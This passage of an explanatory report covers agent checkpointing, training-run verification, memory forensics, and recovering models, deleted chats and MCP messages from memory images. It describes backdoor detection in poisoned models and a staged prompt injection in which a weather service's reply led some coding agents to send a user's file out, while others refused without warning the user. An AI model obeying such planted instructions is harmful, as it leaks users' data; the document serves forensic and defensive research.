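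Without such fixes, a rerun can still come close to the original. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of thousands of answers from OpenAI's service, generated with fixed random seeds. Differences between runs were sparse and mostly arose at a small number of token positions.

### Saving one step of an agent

An AI agent is harder to save than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the model. Suppose a company's agent pays an invoice by reading it from a file, looking up the supplier's bank details on a web page and sending a payment request to the bank. To return to the moment before the payment and repeat the step exactly, the company would need the following.

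| Item | Where it is | How to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | Model server | Keep them, or record the exact versions |
| Token numbers and sampling state | Model server | Log them at every step |
| Pending tasks and approvals | Agent's program | Save the program's state |
| Invoice file and running programs | Agent's machine | Save disk and memory together |
| Supplier's web page | Supplier's server | Keep the page as the agent received it |
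| Bank's reply | Bank's server | Record it |
| The payment itself | Bank | No snapshot can undo it |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing systems and found that they save different parts of this list. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves messages and pending tasks but not the files an agent has changed. The coding agent Cline saves project files and lets users restore them with or without the task history. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents, saves a machine's memory and disk. None of them can return the outside world to an earlier state, so if the company restores the agent to a point before it paid the invoice, the agent may pay it again.

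Returning a program to an earlier state requires restoring its memory and files together. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, the program's memory still holds contents that no longer exist on disk. They found that a typical step of a coding agent changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files, so their system saves only the changes. Saving took 11 milliseconds and restoring took 2, compared with about 1,070 and 425 milliseconds for E2B on the same tasks. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies from one saved state. The model runs elsewhere, so these copies contain neither its weights nor its KV cache.

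Starting many copies from the same point makes controlled experiments possible. In a form of resampling, the company could delete one sentence from the invoice in half of the copies and count how often the agent pays in each half. If it pays in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 5 of 100 without it, the sentence influenced the decision. The experiment needs a simulated bank so that these runs don't send real payments. Replies recorded from the real bank in the original run work only as long as the agent sends the same requests as it did then.

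This is useful evidence about cause and effect, but it covers one invoice and one sentence. It doesn't show how the model got from the sentence to the payment, or which other sentences would have the same effect. An exact replay shows even less, because it only reproduces the payment from a record as long as the original.

### Proving what a company computed

Saved states can also help an outsider check that a company trained a model as it declared. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this as a way to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules in international agreements. AI chips would occasionally save the weights in their memory, or a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change). The company would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips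 and rerun parts of the training to see whether the record leads to the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent training on hidden chips.

Shavit called this a high-level design with open problems. It would not cover small training runs or many of the chips already sold, and it could not stop people from copying a finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), a follow-up that Shavit co-wrote, notes that because of rounding, no two training runs end with exactly the same weights. Inspectors therefore have to compare short segments of training and accept small differences, and they can rerun only a few segments.

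*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of these spot checks. The company publishes a hash of its checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the checker will pick. The checker then loads the state at the start of each chosen segment, reruns the training steps, and measures how far the result is from the declared weights. *OVIG* (2026) also reruns intervals between saved states that the company committed to in advance.

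Spot checks catch large frauds more easily than small ones. If a company faked a fraction f of the segments and a checker reruns k of them at random, the chance of including at least one fake is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of the segments are fake, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one fake. If only one segment in 10,000 is fake, the same 30 checks have a 0.3% chance. Donaghy and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because a few training examples can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

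Donaghy and colleagues made the training of OPEN-1B exactly repeatable, so any difference between a rerun and the original counts as a failure. Their method builds on *Verde* (2025), which introduced software that performs additions in the same order on different types of hardware. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. They published its data, its code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with a suitable GPU, or even an ordinary processor, can rerun a step and compare the result bit for bit. Rerunning every step on one machine isn't practical, so the full check depends on many volunteers covering different steps.

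Exact repeatability made training about five times as expensive as with standard optimised software, so the team trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much data as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks. A complete audit would prove that the declared data and procedure produced these weights. Auditors could then search the data for bias or deliberate tampering, but the audit would not explain how the weights produce a particular answer.

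Checks that could support a treaty are further off. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would take one to five years to develop a way for chips to save their weights. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed checks based on saved weights as needing research and development. Inspectors would also have to rule out secret work, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with how a computing cluster's operator could prove that it ran nothing undeclared.

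*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that rival countries could add to existing data centres fairly quickly. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and each side would recompute the declared work on computers it trusts. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for this kind of recomputation.

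## How do investigators turn a memory image into facts?

Suppose the police seize a running laptop and copy its memory. They want to know which programs were running, which files those programs had open and which other computers they were connected to. The operating system needs the same information, so all of it is somewhere in the memory image, but only as unlabelled bytes. *A Zero-Knowledge Approach to Memory Forensics* (Oliveri, 2023) divides an investigation into acquiring the image, interpreting its data and analysing what the data show about events. To interpret the data, investigators have to close the semantic gap between the raw bytes and what they represent. Oliveri splits this gap into two parts, one about addresses and one about data structures.

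### Following pointers

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones with tables that the operating system keeps in memory. The tables map memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. If they place virtual page 5 in physical page 812, the byte at virtual address 20,580 (5 × 4,096 + 100) is at position 3,326,052 (812 × 4,096 + 100) in the memory image. Pointers contain virtual addresses, but the image is ordered by physical address, so an investigator has to find the tables before following any pointers. The processor's design fixes the format of these tables, and Oliveri showed that on Intel, ARM and RISC-V processors, the format is enough to find them without knowing anything about the operating system.

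The layout of the data structures is harder to work out, because each operating system has its own. Forensic tools rely on a profile, which Oliveri compares to an atlas. Each profile covers one version and configuration of an operating system. It gives the location and size of the kernel's main data structures, and the type and position of every field. Volatility, a widely used forensic tool, has profiles for Windows, Linux and macOS.

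A profile has to match the kernel exactly. Sanna, Maiorca and Giacinto (2026) report in *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* that even minor changes to an Android kernel's configuration move fields around, so they compiled their test device's kernel themselves and generated the profile from the same build. On Windows 11, Volatility 2 could not analyse their images because it had no matching profile, while the newer Volatility 3 needed no preparation.

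With the right profile, the tool starts from an object at a known address. On Linux this can be the record of the kernel's own first process (a process is a running program), named swapper/0. That record points to the next process record, which points to the one after it, and the tool follows these pointers until it returns to the start. Most such lists are doubly linked, meaning each record also points to the previous one. *An OS-agnostic Approach to Memory Forensics* (Oliveri, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti, 2023) found that 79% of Volatility's plugins for Linux and Windows, each of which extracts a particular kind of information, follow doubly linked lists.

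An investigator can use the second pointer to check the first. If record A leads to record B, then B's backward pointer should lead to A. The investigator can also check that the process number is plausible and that the name consists of readable characters. These checks are needed even with a perfect profile, because an image of a running machine can contain the mismatched pointers that Oliveri and Balzarotti measured.

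Each process record also leads to a table of open files. An entry for an ordinary file leads to the file's name, and an entry for a network connection leads to the addresses at both ends. An investigator who follows these pointers might establish that one process had a customer list open and was connected to a server abroad. The pointers alone don't show whether it sent the list to that server.

### A field that moves by eight bytes

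An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an operating system keeps a 40-byte record for each process, made up of five fields of eight bytes. The profile gives this layout:

- bytes 0–7: address of the next record
- bytes 8–15: process number
- bytes 16–23: number of the user who started the process
- bytes 24–31: unused
- bytes 32–39: name

The list starts at address 4000, and the investigator has already translated the addresses. The memory image contains these values:

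| Address of record | Bytes 0–7 | Bytes 8–15 | Bytes 16–23 | Bytes 24–31 | Bytes 32–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 | 4800 | 1 | 0 | 0 | init |
| 4800 | 4400 | 212 | 0 | 1000 | shell |
| 4400 | 4000 | 340 | 0 | 1000 | backup |

The tool starts at 4000, goes to 4800, then 4400, and returns to 4000. It lists three processes, all started by user 0, the administrator on Linux and similar systems. The investigator concludes that "backup" had complete control of the machine and starts looking for the break-in that made this possible.

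But the laptop had a slightly newer version of the operating system. In that version, bytes 16–23 held a priority setting, which is 0 for ordinary programs, and the user number had moved eight bytes later, into space that was previously unused. Read with the correct layout, the memory showed that user 0 had started only "init" and that user 1000, an ordinary account, had started the other two programs, so there had been no break-in.

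None of the checks would have caught this. The list closes properly, the names are readable, the process numbers are all different, and 0 is a valid user number. If the pointer had moved instead, the tool would have stopped at a meaningless address, and the investigator would have known that the profile was wrong. To notice that the user number had moved, the investigator would need to confirm the exact version of the system or compare the result with independent evidence, such as the owner of the files that "backup" created.

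### Scanning for patterns

Following pointers finds only records that are still on a list. When a program ends, the operating system takes its record off the list, but the bytes often stay in memory until something else overwrites them. Malicious software may also hide by removing its own record from the list while it is still running.

Investigators find these records by scanning the whole image for a pattern. *DSCRETE* (Saltaformaggio, Gu and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes patterns based on the values of fields from patterns based on how structures point to one another. A scanner for the invented operating system might look for 40 bytes that begin with a valid address, continue with a small number and end with a readable name. It would find "shell" and "backup", and perhaps a record at address 5200 that no pointer leads to.

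Oliveri did something similar with QNX, a commercial operating system about which little is public. Oliveri scanned the memory image for address-translation tables, using only the rules the processor imposes on them. The scan found all 40 sets of tables in the image, 37 from running processes and three from processes that had already ended.

Scanning gives more false matches than following pointers, because bytes can fit a pattern by chance. How often this happens depends partly on the machine. In 64-bit systems on Intel and ARM processors, the upper bits of a kernel address must all be 1, and few other values fit that pattern. In a 32-bit system, a much larger share of ordinary numbers could be addresses. Oliveri and colleagues found that about 0.12% of the positions they searched in a 64-bit Linux kernel's memory held a possible pointer, compared with about 9% in 32-bit HaikuOS. HaikuOS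 also has more real pointers because it is written mainly in C++, so chance accounts for only some of the difference.

An apparent record that turns up in a scan but not on the list could therefore belong to a finished program or a hidden one, or it could be other data that resembles a record. Investigators learn most by running both methods and examining where the results differ.

### Working without the layout

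Profiles exist for only a few operating systems. Routers, smart appliances and industrial machines use dozens of others, and adding support for a new one takes months of reverse engineering. Several researchers have tried to recover the layout from the data instead.

This can work well for pictures. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2017), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered images that programs such as Google Chrome had left in GPU memory, even though they had no record of the images' width or height. Neighbouring rows of a picture are usually similar, so its data nearly repeat at regular intervals, and the length of the interval gives the width. The recovered images included email text and credit card numbers.

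Most data structures have no such rhythm, but programs often contain many copies of a few types of record. *Digging For Data Structures* (Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, 2008) describes Laika, a system that uses this repetition. Laika divides memory into units the size of a pointer and labels each one as an address, a zero, part of a text string, or other data. In the invented example, the records for "shell" and "backup" both become address, data, zero, data, string. The record for "init" differs in one place because its user number is zero. Laika allows for such differences by giving every mismatch a small probability instead of ruling it out.

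Laika assumes that an object begins wherever some pointer leads, and that it ends no later than the start of the next object. It then searches for the set of objects and classes (types of object) with the highest probability given the memory, using Bayes's rule:

p(classes, objects | memory) ∝ p(memory | classes, objects) × p(objects | classes) × p(classes)

The first factor on the right is high when the labels in memory match the ones the classes predict. The second is 0 if any two objects overlap and 1 otherwise. The third falls with every additional class, so Laika creates a new class only if the improvement in the match outweighs this penalty.

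Cozzie and colleagues tested Laika on seven programs whose real data structures they had recorded. On average, two objects that Laika put in the same class had the same type 68% of the time, and two objects of the same type ended up in the same class 65% of the time. Laika did best on a small game with 215 objects and worst on a file-archiving program with almost 21,000, where both figures were close to 50%. When the researchers gave Laika the position and size of every object, the averages rose to 80% and 70%.

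The condition of the memory explains many of the errors. Live objects filled only 45% of the area where the programs kept their data, and the rest was leftover data and padding. Only 30% of objects contained a pointer, so Laika had to classify most of the others by what pointed to them.

Even imperfect classes can identify a program. Cozzie and colleagues compared the data structures of unknown programs with those of three families of malicious software and made no errors on their test samples. They reported an accuracy above 99%, but this figure is the model's estimate, based on a few dozen samples.

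Laika's classes have no names, so it might find that "shell" and "backup" are the same type of object without identifying that type as a process record or its fourth field as a user number. *DDE* (Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos, 2010) got more accurate layouts by tracking how a program uses its memory while it runs, but investigators who have only a memory image can't do that.

### Starting from one known name

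Oliveri and colleagues found a way to infer what unnamed structures contain. An investigator often knows at least one fact about the machine, such as the name of a running program. They call such a fact a seed. If one entry in a list contains the seed, the values at the same position in the other entries are probably facts of the same kind.

Their tool, Fossil, has four steps:

1. It collects every value in the kernel's memory that could be a pointer, along with readable text that could serve as a seed.
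2. It looks for lists, trees and arrays among the pointers. To find a list, it follows a pointer, adds a fixed number of bytes, reads the pointer there and repeats. It tries many different fixed numbers, because a pointer may lead to the middle of a record.
3. It estimates where each record begins and ends, using the typical distance between records and the positions at which at least 90% of them have a pointer.
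4. It shows the investigator the structures that contain the seeds.

The second step finds many false lists by chance. Doubly linked lists are the most reliable because they require two chains that visit the same records in opposite orders, a constant distance apart.

The researchers tested Fossil on images from 14 systems, including Windows 10, iOS and several hobby projects. Given the names of two running processes, Fossil always found the process list and returned at most six candidates. One name also worked, but the investigator might have to check more candidates, such as 47 on ToaruOS and 114 on HaikuOS. Extracting the structures took a median of 17 minutes and a maximum of almost two hours.

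Fossil can also rank structures without a seed, mainly by how much varied, readable text they contain. More than 81% of the useful structures it recovered this way ranked in the top 20. The process list ranked second on Darwin, the core of Apple's operating systems, but 41st on Windows 10.

Fossil, which works without a profile, was compared with Volatility on Linux. For 69% of the 51 Volatility plugins, Fossil found all the data structures the plugin needs. It missed some lists because they had fewer than three items, and other structures because they contained too little text. In some of the successful cases it found only the starting point, and the investigator would have had to trace the remaining pointers by hand.

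Fossil also found a list that Volatility had missed, of the areas from which the kernel allocates memory. Seven Volatility plugins needed this list but supported only an older allocation system, SLAB. They failed because the test machine used its successor, SLUB. Fossil found the list because its search did not depend on a particular layout.

These results probably overstate Fossil's performance somewhat. The researchers used virtual machines to get consistent images, and images from live machines are often inconsistent. They also had no complete list of the structures in memory, so they could not measure how many of Fossil's results were false or how many structures both tools missed.

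### Borrowing the program's own display code

An investigator who knows every field may still not understand what the fields contain. A PDF editor, for example, may keep a document in memory as a web of compressed pieces, which it assembles only when the user saves the file. DSCRETE avoids working out the encoding by using the program's own code for displaying or saving its data.

To build a DSCRETE scanner, a forensic laboratory first runs the suspect's program with a document of its own and saves or displays that document. DSCRETE records which instructions produced the output and traces them back to the point where the code receives a pointer to the data. The laboratory then restarts the program with the suspect's memory loaded at its original addresses. DSCRETE runs the display code on every address in that memory, using a separate copy of the program for each. Almost every copy crashes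 because the data at its address make no sense. When a copy finishes, its output is usually a real picture, document or message.

Saltaformaggio and colleagues ran 13 tests of DSCRETE on programs including a drawing tool, a chat program and a web server. In 11 of them, it found every item and produced no false ones. In another, it missed one record out of 382. It also recovered things that had not been on the suspect's screen. For example, it recovered seven of the suspect's pictures from the memory of an image viewer that had been displaying only four.

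DSCRETE did much worse on the remaining test, which involved the operations log of the database inside the Firefox browser. About 40% of its output was false, and it missed 35 of 788 real records. DSCRETE relies on the display code it borrows to reject false data, and the code for this log does not check whether the data makes sense. Each record is little more than seven whole numbers, which the code looks up in a table of text, so almost any bytes can produce something that looks like a log entry.

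The method is also slow. Scanning between 400 kilobytes and 5 megabytes took from 15 minutes to just over two hours. At the highest speed in the tests, about 620 bytes per second, scanning a gigabyte would take more than 18 days. DSCRETE also needs a working copy of the exact program that created the data, and it can't handle programs in interpreted languages such as Java. Neural network weights would be a poor target because no ordinary display code turns them into something a person can recognise.

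### Language models as assistants

Sanna and colleagues tested whether language models could help with this work. They ran malicious programs on a Windows 11 virtual machine and an Android emulator, copied the memory five times during the first minute, and processed the images with Volatility. They gave the resulting tables to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and asked for an explanation, a list of suspicious signs and a verdict on whether the program was malicious.

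On Android, GPT-4o mini's verdicts had an average accuracy of 0.93 when it worked from Volatility 3's tables. The researchers tested a small set of apps, all on one kernel version, and did not study whether the models give the same answer twice. Some verdicts also relied on easy clues, such as a suspicious process name. On Windows, the models' verdicts showed limited agreement with those of VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. Gemini's verdicts varied more than GPT-4o mini's. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

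Sanna and colleagues write that language models bridge the semantic gap between memory data and an analyst's understanding. In their experiments, however, Volatility had already used a profile to turn the bytes into objects. The models explained tables, or text that another program had extracted. ChatGPT did help with the profile by suggesting fixes when the Android kernel failed to compile.

The accuracy of 0.93 also applies only to the final verdicts. The researchers did not measure how many statements in the models' explanations were wrong, which an investigator would need to know before using an explanation as evidence. A fluent explanation could even make a wrong profile harder to notice. Given the faulty table from the invented example, a model might explain sensibly why a backup program with administrator rights is suspicious, even though the program never had those rights.

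## Can a model and its conversation be recovered from a memory image?

Researchers have recovered models and conversations from memory images, in some tests with every number intact. Neural networks are easier to decode than an obscure operating system because most run on a few frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose source code is public. Investigators can look up the data structures instead of inferring them. However, all the models in these tests were small, and each ran on a single machine.

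### Rebuilding a network from two memories

An investigator can't get the relevant version of a model from its developer if the model has kept learning since it left the developer. Apple's Face ID, for example, retrains on new pictures of a phone's owner. Oygenblik and colleagues use the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road, misreads a traffic sign and causes a collision. Only the car has the version that misread the sign, because the developer's copy is the original model.

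Their tool, AiP, needs an image of the car's main memory and another of its GPU memory. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the running Python program through the operating system's list of processes. Inside the program it finds the garbage collector, which keeps track of Python's objects so that it can free the ones no longer in use.
2. It searches those objects, up to about 390,000 of them in the tests, for one that looks like a neural network. A name such as "ResNet" is a first clue. AiP then checks that the object leads to layers with names and shapes. This is the model's root object.
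3. From the root object, it collects the name, shape and size of every array of weights.
4. It finds the weights themselves. In PyTorch, pointers lead there from the root object. In TensorFlow, some of these pointers are missing, so AiP searches main memory again for array records with the right name and shape. Each valid record contains the address of the weights, which is usually in GPU memory.
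5. It builds an empty network with the same layers in a new process and copies the weights into it. The old pointers are useless there because the new process has different addresses.

Loading a recovered model or session into a new process so that it runs again is called rehosting.

The fourth step can find several records for the same array. The first layer of one traffic-sign model had 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864 weights, and AiP found three records that might describe them. Two were no longer in use and did not point to a valid region of GPU memory, so AiP kept the third.

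The researchers tested five network designs in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, 30 models in all. AiP recovered every weight of all 30, and each rehosted model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took one to eleven minutes in PyTorch and from 17 minutes to almost six hours in TensorFlow. AiP also worked on two models that were still being trained. The researchers copied the memory every five minutes while they fed the models poisoned training images, and they could tell from the rehosted copies when a backdoor appeared.

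None of the 30 models was a large language model, and the largest had 94.6 million weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 30,000 times as many, spread over many GPUs. AiP also assumes that the model runs on a known framework that nobody has deliberately disguised. Each new framework needs its own module, and each new version of a supported framework needed three to five more data structure definitions. Oygenblik and colleagues accept that a determined developer could defeat AiP by redesigning the framework and the GPU software beneath it, but they think this would be too much work in most cases. Confidential computing is a more ordinary obstacle that can stop investigators from getting the memory images.

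### Looking for a planted fault

The researchers also tested whether recovering the model helps an investigation. They trained 32 traffic-sign models, 24 of them on data that included poisoned images, in which a small mark on a sign was meant to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. They then looked for these backdoors in two ways.

The white-box method, Neural Cleanse, needs the model's weights. For each type of sign, it searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model classify it as that type. If one type needs an unusually small change, the model probably has a backdoor. The black-box method, AEVA, uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

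| Result | White-box (Neural Cleanse) | Black-box (AEVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models in which it found the backdoor | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Backdoors it reported that did not exist | 4 | 0 |
| Clean models it wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Time per poisoned model | About an hour and a half | 41 to 58 hours |

The article's text reports 32 correct detections, but its detailed results list only 24 poisoned models. All four false positives were in poisoned models, where Neural Cleanse reported a false backdoor as well as the real one. The researchers could rule these out because the real backdoor needed a much smaller change to the picture.

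AEVA's highest score for a real backdoor was 2.57, well below the 4.0 needed to report one. But the comparison involves only one black-box method and one task, so it doesn't show that black-box testing always fails. The researchers had also planted the kind of fault that Neural Cleanse looks for.

Still, the white-box result provides some understanding of the model as well as recovering data. Neural Cleanse reconstructs an approximate version of the mark, which an investigator can add to new pictures to see whether the model misreads them. The reconstruction meets part of the definition of understanding for this one behaviour, because it is a short account that predicts what the model will do in untried conditions. It doesn't explain how the model recognises an ordinary stop sign.

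### Deleted chats on a phone

Language model apps that run entirely on a phone leave no record on a company's server. Xu and colleagues examined one such app, called Iris, and found no chat history in the phone's storage. When they started a new chat, the app discarded its pointer to the old KV cache but left the cached values in memory.

Their tool, ORISA, recovers such chats. They tested it on 10 Android apps, each with three models and two sizes of context window (256 and 512 tokens), for a total of 60 configurations. The context window is the number of most recent tokens available to the model in a session. In each configuration, the researchers typed in invented project notes, such as a code name or a PIN, until the conversation had more than 1,024 tokens. They then deleted the chat and copied the app's memory.

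ORISA recovered all the tokens and KV cache values that had been in the context window. It also recovered some older data, because the software doesn't immediately erase what falls outside the window. On average, it found 38.02% of the older tokens and 32.60% of their KV values. The article's abstract gives different figures, apparently because of a mix-up between the average for one app and the total.

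The average conversation had 1,056 tokens. ORISA recovered about 58% of them, 384 from inside the window and 233 from outside it, and the rest were gone. Recovery also requires that the phone be on and the app still running, and a new conversation can overwrite the old one. ORISA mainly supports apps that use llama.cpp, but the researchers adapted it to another program, mllm, and recovered a session there too.

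Rehosting a session requires the exact model file. Token 32,831 may stand for a different piece of text in another model. The KV cache is even more specific to the model, because its keys were computed with particular weights and would not properly match queries computed with different ones. A model with a different number of heads can't use the cache at all.

ORISA finds the model file by comparing the models in the phone's storage with details left in memory, such as the type of model, the number of layers and heads, and the number format. These details may not identify a single file, although Xu and colleagues call the combination a unique fingerprint. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) changes the weights but usually leaves these details unchanged. If a phone held both an original model and a fine-tuned version, both might match, and the session could run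 with the wrong weights. An investigator could check by using each file to recompute part of the cache from the recovered tokens, then comparing the results with the cache found in memory.

### What a rehosted chat can prove

ORISA lets an investigator continue the suspect's conversation with the model. It gives the rehosted session a larger window of 1,024 tokens, so the model can use the older data again. The researchers had given each session 94 notes on average, of which 27 were still in the original window. When they asked the rehosted sessions to list the notes, the models correctly listed 46 on average.

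The researchers then tested whether rehosting changes a model's answers. They asked 15 questions in each of 30 original sessions and in its rehosted copy. Ten questions were about notes the model had seen, and five were about things nobody had mentioned. They told the models to answer only from earlier messages and to say so if the information wasn't there.

In the original sessions, the model invented an answer to 26 of the 450 questions, and for 9 it failed to give a correct answer it had seen. The totals were the same in the rehosted sessions. In one case, the researchers asked for a client's passphrase that had never come up, and the model replied "DEBUG-ON-2025".

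Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat a rehosted session's answers as credible evidence of what the model would have said if the session had continued. The test supports this for short factual questions. But a court is more likely to ask what the user did, and the same test gives reason for caution about using the answers as evidence of that. The models invented an answer to 26 of the 150 questions about things nobody had mentioned, or about one in six, and even a perfect copy of a model would be as unreliable as the original.

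The article also suggests asking a rehosted session about the suspect's intentions. The model has no information about the suspect except what is in the conversation, so anything it adds is a guess. Xu and colleagues warn that an investigator's own questions can influence the answers, and point out that the investigator can always return to the recovered state. Returning to that state removes the influence of earlier questions, but the current question can still influence the answer.

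The recovered tokens are much better evidence, because they contain the conversation, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. But in a session from the app ChatterUI, the recovered text also included instructions that the app had added, which an investigator could mistake for something the user typed. Tokens also can't show who was using the phone. A rehosted session is most useful for finding leads to check against the tokens.

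### Working backwards from internal states

An investigator might find some of a model's internal vectors but no tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that those vectors almost certainly identify the text. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.

Let r(s; θ) be the vector that a model with weights θ computes at the last token of a prompt s, after the final layer. The theorem covers models that start from random weights θ₀ and train for any finite number of steps T. With probability 1, any two different prompts s and s′ within the model's maximum length satisfy

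r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

The proof considers the squared distance between the two vectors as the weights vary:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in the network are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To show that h isn't zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one set of weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors. They construct such weights, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs into the final vector.

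The weights for which the two prompts collide therefore form a set with no volume. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in that set, just as a random point on the paper has zero probability of lying on the curve. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is still zero. Training also has zero probability of producing a collision, because a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set with none.

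The theorem assumes training steps of a limited size and smooth activation functions, which rules out some common ones such as ReLU. It also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. Exceptions exist only if someone builds them on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same row in the embedding table.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models and found none in billions of comparisons. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and also found none at full precision or with activations rounded to eight bits. Rounding to four bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss also points out that the proof doesn't cover low-precision training or clipping (limiting the size of weights or updates), both of which are common.

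The theorem can't be literally true on a real computer. The final vector of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, which at two bytes each makes 32,768 bits. Choosing one of 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 34,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible vectors, and some prompts must share one. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so two real conversations might still never share a vector, but only experiments can test that, because the theorem doesn't prove it.

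Even if only one prompt fits a vector, finding it efficiently is difficult, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Nikolaou and colleagues offer an algorithm called SIPIT, but it requires the model's weights and the vectors for every position in one layer, not just the last position.

SIPIT recovers one token at a time. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on one token after another until the vector matches. It then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way, and so on. For a 256-token conversation with Llama 3.2, this takes at most 256 × 128,256 trials, or about 33 million. Guessing the whole conversation at once would take up to 128,256^256 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method for recovering a prompt from the final vector alone.

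A memory image rarely contains all the vectors SIPIT needs, but it does contain the KV cache, and Nikolaou and colleagues mention decoding a leaked cache as a natural use for their method. The first layer should be especially easy to decode. In Llama 3.2, a token's key in that layer depends only on the token and its position, so an investigator could compare it with the keys that all 128,256 tokens would produce at that position.

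Recovering the text requires no knowledge of what the numbers represent, because SIPIT just runs the model, compares the results and tries again. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights before any training, when its output is nonsense. Someone can therefore recover a text from a vector without learning anything about what the model does with that text.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question. SIPIT might recover the question word for word, but the operator probably has it already. The operator wants to know which words led to the refusal, what the model computed from them, and whether a different wording would have changed the result. Methods that translate activations into text are aimed at something closer to this, since they try to describe what the model computed from its input.

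### Recovering what an agent did

Agents also leave the messages they exchange with other software in memory. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to services such as a weather service or a database. An agent first asks a service which tools it offers, then sends requests to use them. These messages are plain text with labelled fields, so the semantic gap is small. For example, a request might name the tool "get_current_weather" and give a city.

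*With or Without Logs*, by Satter, Salmon and colleagues, describes MCPRecon, a 2026 tool that searches a memory image for MCP messages. It looks for standard words that every MCP message contains, extracts the text around them and checks that this text follows the protocol. Each request has an identifier that the reply repeats, so MCPRecon can match the two.

Satter and colleagues tested two coding agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with three arrangements of external services each. In each arrangement, one prompt made the agent list the available tools and two made it use them. When the researchers ran the arrangements separately, MCPRecon found the messages for all 18 prompts. When they ran everything on one machine before copying its memory, it found them for only 12, probably because later activity had overwritten the rest. The researchers therefore warn that a missing message doesn't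 prove that an agent did nothing.

They also staged an attack by changing a weather service so that its fourth reply contained hidden instructions. These told the agent to find a certain file on the user's computer and send its contents back in another weather request. Agents running Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions. Agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the attack and refused, but didn't directly warn the user.

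MCPRecon recovered the request in which the agent had put the stolen data in the country field. Neither MCPRecon nor a manual search found the reply with the hidden instructions. From this memory image, an investigator could prove that the agent had sent the file to the weather service but not why, and so could not rule out the user, the model or the service as the cause.

### From what happened to why

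*FALC* (Forensic AI Life Cycle), a broader survey of evidence by Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), shows the same difference. It sorts the traces of an AI system into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into other software, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, because evidence from one can help explain a crime in another.

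Staeves and colleagues then paired these traces with questions an investigator might ask, and judged whether existing methods could answer them.

| Question | Can investigators get the evidence? | Can they analyse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who was accountable? | With established methods | With established methods |
| What did the AI system do? | With established methods | With established methods |
| Did someone change the training data? | Mostly with established methods | Existing methods need adapting, or new ones are needed |
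| Which user input led to the system's action? | With established methods | New methods are needed |
| What are the model's purpose and capabilities? | With established methods | New methods are needed |

In this scheme, the hardest questions depend on how a model reached its conclusion, and getting the evidence is rarely the main problem. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a model's output, but according to Staeves and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated them for forensic use. Most need suitable input data, which investigators may not have, and give results with an unknown margin of error, which would be hard to defend in court.

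Staeves and colleagues therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, such as audits, test results and version histories, and often to examine the model last. They applied FALC to the US investigation of a crash in which an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they found in the public file, 26 belonged to governance and quality assurance, including policies on drivers' training and phone use. This is only one case, and the ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgements.

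The backdoor search on the traffic-sign models is a partial exception to their pessimism, since it used a model's weights to answer a question about its behaviour. But a real investigation would be harder, because nobody would know beforehand whether the model had a fault or what kind to look for.

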